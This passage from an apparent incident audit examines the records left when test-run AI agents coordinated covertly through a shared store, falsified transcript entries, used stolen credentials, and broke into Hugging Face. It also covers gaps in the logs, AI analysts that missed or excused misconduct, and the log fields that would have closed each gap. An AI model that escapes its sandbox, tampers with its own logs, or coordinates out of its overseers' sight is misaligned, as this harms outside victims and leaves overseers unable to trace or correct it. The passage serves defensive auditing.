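The check also does not show whether agents had removed messages from the board. Wijk and colleagues looked for this in the transcripts and found only failed attempts to edit or delete messages. But OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that ran the store, and the investigators had no transcripts from that day. An outside witness that checked the board every hour would have exposed later deletions.

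### What the transcripts left out

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and assumed that the steps between two such moments were evenly spaced.

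To test this method, they hid known times and estimated them from the neighbouring ones. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test gives little evidence of accuracy over long stretches without any. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times that an agent had seen were right to within a few seconds, and the ten that were estimated were right to within a few minutes.

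The rebuilt times are accurate enough for the history of a five-day attack, but not for deciding which of two agents made a discovery first. In one case, they put an act of tampering before the board existed, which the investigators think is wrong. Vector clocks would not have helped, because the harness did not detect that the agents were exchanging messages and so could not have attached stamps to them.

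OpenAI's systems also sometimes reset an agent and its container to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of the transcript. Two of the 100 sampled messages came from a period erased this way. The same agent wrote both, and its later reasoning mentions finding messages on the board that it did not remember sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased the records of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

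Some transcripts also seem to end too early. The board contains messages from their agents, or from scripts those agents had started, dated between half an hour and three and a half hours after the transcript stops. Around the start of 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and by that morning the runs of all the known coordinators of the attack had ended. The investigators don't know why so many stopped at once. It could have been a time limit, a crash or a person. If the agents had kept running, the attack might have gone much further.

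Agents also sent some messages through other parts of the store, an outside service and datasets on Hugging Face. The first message board of these test runs was in a different part of the store and started about five hours before the main one. OpenAI estimates that the copied board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the store. Wijk and colleagues found this estimate plausible but did not examine it carefully.

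Agents falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though all the cases the investigators found were small tests. The two main reports seem to disagree here, since OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The reports may be describing different logs, in which case an auditor would need to know which of OpenAI's logs the agents could influence.

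The hardest thing to reconstruct was who had asked whom to do what. During its active periods, one coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed work on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received a task that originated with this coordinator. No person had authorised any of these assignments, so the harness had no delegation chain to record. The investigators had to infer one from the messages and the reasoning of the agents that read them.

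The investigators also couldn't rerun any part of the attack to see what would have changed it. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI had deactivated it and encrypted its files after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant they could study the model only through what it had written in July.

### AI analysts and their mistakes

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so three people could read only selected passages. Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's publicly available model at the time. This used about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, ignoring the work on the message board. The AI analysts searched the full set twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, and wrote well over a thousand pages.

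The investigators found several errors in this work, some only after a while. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart it made, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten hits, three to six of which were real. The search for falsified entries found 96 transcripts but missed at least one case that the investigators knew about from other evidence.

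The analysts also made mistakes of judgement, often adopting the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it replied that the first analyst may have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the action.

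GPT-5.6 Sol had also been the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident they would have detected any. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But nobody had enough time, so without AI analysts most of the evidence would have gone unread.

An investigator can limit these risks by having another company's model repeat the most important searches, and by measuring the analysts' error rate with planted episodes, as in the acceptance test for a log. The analysts would also have had less to do if the log had recorded which agent wrote each message. Tracing 100 messages would then have been a lookup instead of a search through about 1,300 long transcripts.

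### Hugging Face's half of the evidence

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company first tried models hosted by other companies, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The METR and Redwood investigators ran into similar filters until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters. Anyone who may need to analyse such a log should therefore arrange access in advance to a model whose filters won't block the work.

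In a fuller timeline on 27 July, Hugging Face reported about 17,600 recovered actions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that they came from the agent's own logs on a code sandbox it had used. According to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), 4,914 of the actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents first got data out of Hugging Face's servers, so the company's own systems could have recorded few of them. A victim can't plan on finding the attacker's logs, and a more careful attacker would have deleted them.

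The record of actions was much less useful for establishing the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI describes the attack similarly. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mostly wanted to know how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. A download of private test files looks the same in either case, so evidence of the motive must come from the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and colleagues quote both at length. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning, which leaves outside readers no way to check its account.

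### Warnings before the attack and the delay after it

OpenAI had seen parts of this behaviour weeks earlier. Its report gives the following sequence:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 26 May | Around this date, an internal team notices an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After a security alert, staff trace unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run that uses the store as a message board. The staff on call advise that the run need not stop |
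| 5 July | Staff find that someone has gained administrator control of the store, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume, with a rebuilt store |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to another ExploitGym run |
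| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company again |

On 20 July, four days after the public announcement, the two companies compared their findings by phone or email. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI had found. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up OpenAI's server name and an outside storage account that the agents had used. Each company held details that the other could recognise, but they had to contact each other to match them.

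The delay occurred even though OpenAI had the relevant log. On 10 July, agents had posted working Hugging Face credentials to the message board, which was on OpenAI's own computers. Searching the board for "Hugging Face" on 16 July would very probably have revealed the connection. But OpenAI states that the leaders responsible for incident response had not been aware of the board or its significance in early July. The people who knew about the board therefore had no particular reason to connect it with news of an attack on another company.

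OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but the company made the claim after it knew what to look for.

### OpenAI's review of older logs

After the incident, OpenAI searched the reasoning, actions and outputs of millions of past training and test runs. It traced the agents' first file in the store to 20 April and their first message to 12 May. It also found that one of the research model's training runs had rewarded improvised communication between agents, and that the more serious cases became much more frequent during that run.

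This part of the explanation was outside the scope that OpenAI had set for METR and Redwood. An investigator needed the training logs from the spring to find it, because no record from July could have contained it. A model's training can explain behaviour that none of its instructions called for, so those logs belong in the audit trail for the July test, though few people would think to include them.

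The review later found other incidents. OpenAI disclosed six more in September, the first under its new disclosure policy, according to Forlini's (2026) *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the company had notified dozens of organisations and expected the review to take several months. The Medicare breach was one of the cases the review uncovered.

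Mediafax also reports that OpenAI had misinterpreted some of its alerts. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, OpenAI took this as a sign that the agent had failed to reach the outside, even though its requests had gone out to other organisations' services. A log can prevent this confusion by recording in separate fields whether a request left the sandbox and whether it got a useful answer.

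### Which records someone could have known to keep

Most of the gaps in the July records would have been cheap to close:

| Gap | Record that would have closed it | Could anyone have known beforehand? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Times of individual actions | A timestamp in every transcript entry | Yes, it is one of the most basic fields in any log |
| Activity lost in resets | A transcript stored outside the container, with an entry for each reset | Yes, since the resets were part of OpenAI's own system |
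| Runs that stop without explanation | A final entry with the reason and the number of entries | Yes, because every run ends somehow |
| Authors and readers of messages | The agent's identity on every read and write in the shared store | Yes, at the latest after the discovery in May |
| Deleted messages | Regular counts and hashes of the store's contents, kept elsewhere | Yes, once staff knew that agents were using it to communicate |
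| Messages by other channels | A log of all traffic leaving each sandbox | In part. Nobody could have listed the channels, but nearly all of them used the network |
| Falsified entries | A record of which programs ran, kept out of the agents' reach | In part. The need for a second writer was known, but few operators expected agents to tamper with their own transcripts |
| Tasks that agents gave each other | No single field. It takes the full messages, with their authors and readers | Hardly, because the agents were supposed to be isolated |

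A designer who listed an investigator's questions about ExploitGym before April would probably have left out "What did the agents write to each other?", because the agents had no approved way to write to each other. But a general rule to record who reads and writes anything that several agents can reach would still have covered the message board, because the rule applies to the store whatever the agents use it for.

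Until early July, even that rule was hard to follow at OpenAI because many of its agents shared one set of credentials for the store.
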